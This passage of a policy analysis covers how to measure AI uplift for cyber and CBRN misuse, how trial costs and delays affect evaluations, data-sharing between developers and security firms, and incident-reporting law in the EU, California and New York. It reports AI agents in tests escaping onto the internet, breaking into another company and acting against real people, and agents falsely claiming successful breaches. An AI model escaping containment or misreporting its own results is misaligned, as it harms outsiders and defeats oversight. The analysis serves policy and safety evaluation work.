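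Evaluators should count the attacker's own hours separately from the agent's, since an agent can work unattended. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents get further when testers spend more on computing, so evaluators should also state the computing budget. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the average cost of a success. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time at $50 an attempt costs $250 per success, while one that succeeds 50% of the time at $400 an attempt costs $800. The cheaper agent would suit a criminal with many possible targets, but a spy with only one target would need the higher success rate.

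### Grading weapons plans that nobody may carry out

In CBRN trials, harmless practical tasks show what people can do but cover only parts of a project. Written plans can cover the whole project, but the experts who grade them have to guess whether the plans would work.

In a study led by Amazon researchers, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write attack plans for an imaginary attacker with a fixed budget, using either ordinary internet search or an unreleased model. One group used both, on separate days. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan, and another expert joined when the scores were far apart. The graders judged how accurate and complete each stage was and estimated its chance of success.

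Before the study, the researchers defined material uplift as an improvement that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and equal to at least 10% of the scale. The improvement also had to appear both among people who wrote plans from scratch with the model and among those who used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological part met this definition. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is evidence that the mitigations worked under test, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

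Fixing the rule in advance prevented the researchers from choosing a convenient one later, but this one could miss serious effects. An increase in the estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would not count because it is only 9 percentage points, although it is a tenfold rise. A model that greatly helped people write new plans, but not revise old ones, would also not count as providing material uplift, even though an attacker needs only one way to benefit. A rule for rare, catastrophic events should consider both relative and absolute increases, and should treat each kind of help separately.

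The experts' estimates also need checking, because the specialists and forecasters who predicted Active Site's results expected far more people to succeed than actually did. Evaluators could ask graders to score written plans for harmless laboratory tasks, have people carry out those plans, and see how often the graders were right. This test would identify graders who deserve little trust, but passing it would not prove that a grader can judge a weapons plan.

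### Results that arrive too late

The main trials with people tested models from 2025 and published their results in 2026:

| Study | Models | When the test took place | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Mid-2025, with new ones added in August | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| RAND's trial of chatbots | As of August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 | May 2026 |
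| RAND's test of an agent | As of April 2026 | Spring 2026 | June 2026 |

RAND published its chatbot results about nine months after the models it tested were released. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have grown almost fourfold while RAND was running the trial and preparing the results. By December 2026, the newest models in either trial with human participants were about 16 months old.

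Delay matters more when a trial finds that a model gives novices no clear benefit, because that finding may be out of date within months. If the trial finds that the model does help them, later models with similar safeguards will probably help at least as much. Decision-makers could reasonably give findings of no clear benefit an expiry date.

RAND's test of an agent took much less time because it didn't involve recruiting anyone. Evaluators could test the agent alone on the same tasks whenever a major model comes out, and repeat the trial with people if the agent's results improve sharply. This works as an early warning only if an agent's performance on its own predicts what novices can do with it, so occasional trials with people would have to confirm that it does. The prediction may be weak for laboratory work, which depends on manual skill.

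Much of the remaining delay comes from preparation. A permanent team could have tasks, ethics approval, a laboratory and a list of willing participants ready before it receives a model. Amazon's study shows that a developer can also run a large trial before releasing a model. But Paskov and colleagues warn that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years. A permanent team also can't shorten the eight weeks that novices spend learning laboratory work.

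### Many small trials or one large one?

Researchers could replace one trial of 317 people per group with six trials of 53 per group, each testing a newer model. The results would stay more current, but if AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, each trial would have only about a 21% chance of finding a significant difference. A difference would have to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant, so any trial that detected the true 6.6-point rise would greatly overestimate it. If AI had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the six trials would wrongly find one.

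The small trials are much more useful if they share the same tasks and success criteria and the researchers plan from the start to combine them. Together they would have about as much power as the large trial to detect an average effect, and they could also reveal a steep trend and include different kinds of participants. Without common tasks, researchers couldn't tell whether a change in results came from the model or the test.

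*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues, after a pilot, that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of pursuing statistical power, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description is valuable. The later analysis of Active Site participants' conversations found that bad advice, as well as clumsiness, had held people back, which a success rate could not have shown. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models and adding safeguards, and a detailed description of twenty people can't show whether AI doubles the chance of a rare success.

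It seems best to test the agent alone for every major model, run small trials with shared tasks once or twice a year, and run a large trial when the cheaper tests suggest a change that would affect a decision. Paskov and colleagues similarly conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

### Cost, ethics and dangerous publication

A large laboratory trial would be expensive. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. The same trial with 317 people per group would take about 94,000 hours, or $1.9 million in wages alone at an assumed $20 an hour. Grading also takes a lot of expert work. Gupta and colleagues' participants produced roughly 700 plans, each of which needed at least four gradings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could do a first round of grading for experts to check, though evaluators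 would need to compare the AI's scores carefully with human ones.

These sums are small compared with what developers spend on building models, but large for a university or a non-profit. Sharing tasks would spread the cost. Testing the agent alone costs so much less (RAND spent less than $20 on AI usage) that cost is no reason to skip it.

A realistic trial raises an ethical concern because it might teach participants to do harm. Harmless stand-in tasks reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the skills used to grow ordinary cells may also have harmful uses. Organisers can screen participants, keep the tasks separate and avoid teaching the steps that link them. An ethics board approved Active Site's trial, and specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on it.

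In intrusion tests, the greater danger may come from the agents themselves. AISI's agents acted against real people during a test in July 2026. The same month, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. To protect outsiders, the simulated network should contain copies of the outside services an attacker would use, with no connection to the real ones. This makes the test slightly less realistic, which evaluators should state in their results.

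Publishing a trial could also help attackers, by revealing which step limits them or which kind of advice gets them past it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed having an independent advisory board review such risks, and writing different versions of a report for different readers. Active Site's advisory board had to authorise publication of its trial. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models. A board without funders' representatives would be better placed to approve publication of an unwelcome result.

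Most of the information readers need to judge a trial is safe to publish. Researchers can report the number and background of the participants, the time allowed, the kind of AI access, the success criterion in general terms, and the results with their margins of error. They can keep the plans, the conversations and the details of sensitive tasks for vetted reviewers. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave out harmless details, such as whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise.

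## Who holds the missing evidence, and what must they disclose?

Much of the evidence missing from the public record already exists, but different organisations hold different parts of it. AI developers have users' conversations with their models, security firms and victims have traces of intrusions, and governments have criminal files and classified test results. EU and Californian law require developers to report some serious harms to the authorities, but generally not customers' failed attempts to cause harm. The reports mostly stay confidential.

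### Who sees what

| Holder | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What a user asked, what the model answered and which commands an agent ran | Whether an intrusion worked, or whether someone acted on advice about weapons |
| Security firms | Traffic and programs on their customers' networks and machines | The attacker's instructions to an AI system |
| Victims | What the intruder reached and what the damage cost | Who the intruder was and whether AI was involved |
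| Governments | Suspects' devices, witness statements, intelligence and classified tests | Conversations on developers' servers, unless they obtain them by legal process |
| Independent researchers | Published reports, open-weight models and servers that attackers left exposed | Most of what the others hold |

Developers often see only part of how their models are used, and almost nothing when people run open-weight models themselves. Resellers sell access to commercial models through pools of fraudulent accounts, so the developer may see the reseller's account without knowing who is behind it. If an attacker runs agents on a victim's stolen API keys, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, the activity appears under the victim's name. The victim could notice it, but Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone says that most large companies it advises monitor AI use on their own systems little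 or not at all.

CyberScoop reports concern about how heavily US agencies rely on commercial AI companies to explain the threat, because access to the most advanced models and the expertise to test them are concentrated in those companies. A developer that advises a government on the danger of its own product has a conflict of interest, even if its advice is sound.

### What joining two records would reveal

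Anthropic has already shared some of its data on banned accounts with Verizon, which publishes an annual study of data breaches. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This is evidence that attackers mostly use AI for familiar methods. But the data describe what people asked Claude to do, and Guru and colleagues do not report matching the accounts to particular breaches.

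An invented case shows what such matching could add. A developer bans an attacker whose agents tried to break into 1,000 companies and reported success at 100. A security firm protects 200 of the 1,000. The agents claimed to have breached 20 of those 200, but the firm's records confirm only five of the claimed breaches and show one more that the agents did not report.

The developer would estimate a 10% success rate if it had only its own logs. The security firm would see six intrusions, but might have no evidence that they were connected or that AI was involved. If the two combined their records, they would know that the agents got into 3% of the firm's customers and that three-quarters of the successes the agents claimed against those customers were false. They could also work out how long each intrusion lasted before anyone noticed. The 3% might not hold for the other 800 companies, which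 could have weaker protection.

The same exercise could settle some of the doubts about GTG-1002. The targets' own records would show which of Claude's claims were true. They would not measure uplift, but investigators who had followed the group for years could at least compare this campaign with the group's earlier ones.

For weapons, the most informative comparison would be between the accounts that developers have flagged and the records of police or laboratory suppliers. It could show how many people asked a model for help and then tried to get materials. It would also be much more intrusive than comparing records of attacked companies, because most people in the developers' files have probably done nothing illegal.

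### Is misuse the most important gap?

The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the most consequential gap in governance is "not a capability gap but an evidence gap on actual misuse". The Forum, a non-profit that brings together governments, companies and civil society, wrote the July white paper with the General Purpose AI Policy Lab. The paper reasons that policymakers can now assume attackers use AI, so how often they use it matters less than how much it helps them and what damage follows. Developers and government institutes have spent three years improving tests of what models can do, but those tests leave out much of what happens on real networks. There is also no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related.

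The paper presents CrowdStrike's ambiguous 89% rise as growth in "AI-enabled adversary operations". It also reports that in the fastest intrusions the median time from entry to data theft fell to 72 minutes, about four times as fast as a year earlier. It doesn't say how many of the more than 750 incidents behind that figure involved AI.

The Forum's argument is largely right for intrusion. AISI's cyber range tests have already shown that agents can take over a simulated company, but nobody can say how often agents succeed against real companies or how much damage they add. However, evidence of misuse is only available after the misuse has happened. In July the Forum described fully autonomous operations as uncommon, and the Cairn campaign began that September. AISI's tests had pointed towards such campaigns months earlier.

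The Forum makes this argument only about cyberspace, and it doesn't apply to CBRN weapons. The public record of weapons misuse consists almost entirely of requests and early preparations, so a government that wanted better evidence of harm before acting would have to wait for the kind of attack it was trying to prevent.

### Two proposals for shared records

The Forum has set up a network called INTAiC to produce an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition planned for November 2026. The Index is meant to combine five kinds of information:

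- patterns of abuse that developers see on their models
- signs of AI in malware, phishing and attack infrastructure
- data on how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws
- prices and products on criminal markets
- anonymised records of harm to hospitals, charities and other targets

The network will also brief international bodies and train governments with less expertise. A companion paper, the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), discusses who should do research in the public interest.

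Members keep control of their own data and contribute only what they already publish or choose to share. This makes them easier to recruit, but the Index will have many of the same errors as existing incident counts. A company could leave out an embarrassing case without anyone noticing. Combined summaries also can't be matched case by case. The Forum accepts that pooled data may not show whether AI improved a particular attack and expects the benefit to come from trends. It says signals such as the success rate of automated phishing would measure uplift, but they can't do that without a baseline.

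RAND's proposal comes closer to the invented match. Aguirre and colleagues, reporting on the trial of chatbots for network intrusion, recommend that developers and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. They also want regulators to make developers report how much uplift their models might provide. Neither measure could replace the other, because the database would record attackers' actions and the reports would cover models' capabilities.

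Making such a database "widely accessible" may be too ambitious, because records detailed enough to match could identify victims and show attackers which of their operations investigators had found. Two companies could avoid some of this risk by comparing encrypted lists of targets using private set intersection, which reveals only the entries that both lists contain. Ordinary scrambling of the names would not be enough, since anyone could scramble a list of well-known companies in the same way and look for matches. The public could then get the totals while vetted investigators worked with the individual cases.

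### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on reporting incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, including some used in education or the courts. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the obligations for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Article 55 matters more here because it covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers of these models must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

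Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the Commission could begin enforcing it only on 2 August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign the code must show compliance in some other way.

The code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets a deadline for each kind of harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

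| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in them. The developer must then update it at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the causes and any safeguards that failed. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A common format would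 make cases easier to compare, but the code doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. It does require developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments where this is needed to deal with systemic risks.

These rules will produce little evidence about open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because developers can't see how those models are used. The code partly addresses this by having developers check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report incidents. These steps also make it harder for a developer to avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents.

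### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

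The definition is much narrower than the EU's. The category most relevant to misuse is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. An espionage campaign in which a person directed the agents, such as GTG-20006's, would therefore not qualify in this category, however much damage it did. The other categories concern stolen models, loss of control and models that deceive their developers.

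California exempts the reports from its public-records law, although the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The Act doesn't require an independent audit, but large developers must explain how they use outside assessors, so readers can see whether anyone outside the company checked its work.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents to the state. The deadline doesn't apply to misuse that falls outside the definition of an incident.

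### Does misuse count if nobody proves harm?

The EU's code requires a developer to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused one of the listed harms, even if it has no proof. A failed attack counts as a "near miss" and usually doesn't have to be reported. The code calls for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen.

| What a customer did | EU code of practice | California's Act |
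|---|---|---|
| Used agents to break into a company and steal its data | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | Report only if the attack was catastrophic and lacked meaningful human oversight |
| Used agents to attack a company, but failed | No report | No report |
| Got accurate instructions for making a toxin, but hurt nobody | No report | No report |
| Used a model's instructions to kill one person | Report within 10 days | Probably no report |

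Even the first row is open to dispute in Europe. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property, and doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The code adds them, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in counts only if it led to a harm on the Act's list. A large theft of personal data would probably count, because EU law protects such data as a fundamental right.

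The word "incident" is also unclear. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act doesn't define it, and that the Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as generally an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. An agent that skilfully carries out a criminal's instructions may have performed as well as its developer expected, but the developer meant it to refuse, so its compliance could also count as a deviation. The guidance concerns high-risk systems under Article 73, so it doesn't settle how Article 55 applies to misuse.

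Most of the weapons cases in the public record fall outside both sets of rules. Neither the scientists who used Claude for worrying virus research nor the ChatGPT users who asked about poisons are known to have caused any of the listed harms. Anthropic chose to publish its cases, and a newspaper revealed OpenAI's.

### Must a developer report a dangerous user?

Neither the EU's code nor California's Act imposes a general duty to report a dangerous customer. The code's list of required information doesn't include the user's identity. California's 24-hour rule can require a developer to contact the police, but only once a critical safety incident has occurred. No US federal law required OpenAI to tell the authorities about the users it banned.

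Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. It requires a company that stores information for its users to promptly inform the police or courts if it learns of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. It isn't settled whether this covers developers that store chatbot conversations. If it does, a developer might have to report a user who asks for a toxin and mentions killing a relative, but probably not one who only asks how the toxin works.

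US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, so a duty to report users would not be entirely new. But that material is itself illegal, and a reviewer can usually recognise it. A question about a pathogen is harder to judge, because a student or a novelist might ask the same thing as a murderer.

False reports would be common because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence, and its filter flags 90% of them but only 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. Reporting them all would expose tens of thousands of private conversations to the police and give officers more than 100 false leads for each real one. Human reviewers could remove most of the harmless cases, but they would also dismiss some dangerous people, as OpenAI did with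 the future Tumbler Ridge attacker. A duty to report only when a reviewer finds both a credible threat and signs of preparation would be easier to justify than a duty to report every alarming question.

### What holders could safely release

Privacy is a much weaker objection to publishing totals. OpenAI could say how many users asked for help with biological weapons or poisons, how many received an answer that experts judged usable, how many it banned and how many it referred to the police. The public would learn more from those four numbers than from "hundreds of users", without seeing anyone's prompts. Companies would need to combine very small groups, since a count of one in a named country could identify someone.

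Secrecy about methods is easier to justify. A developer that published the requests its filters missed would show attackers what to try next, and a security firm that described an intruder too soon might prompt the intruder to change tools. In its contribution to the white paper, INTERPOL asks for shared reporting that protects ongoing investigations, personal data, sensitive techniques and national procedures. Delay solves part of this problem, because police can release more after a trial and a developer can describe a weakness after fixing it. But instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after a delay, and details about AI agents soon lose their value. Organisations can still publish totals promptly when they have to delay the details.

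Developers also fear that a report will be used against them in court. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. A victim's lawyer would want to read the developer's analysis of which safeguards failed. Lawmakers could bar the use of such a report in lawsuits but let victims prove the same facts with other evidence. Exempting developers from all liability would remove one of their reasons to prevent the harm.

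Outsiders can't check totals or match them with other records, so some of them need to see the individual cases. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers who want data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and whether they can keep the data secure. A similar scheme for AI misuse could let approved researchers work with logs and intrusion records on a secure system and take away only results that reviewers had cleared. The regulator would have to choose the researchers, because a developer might prefer those least likely to embarrass it.
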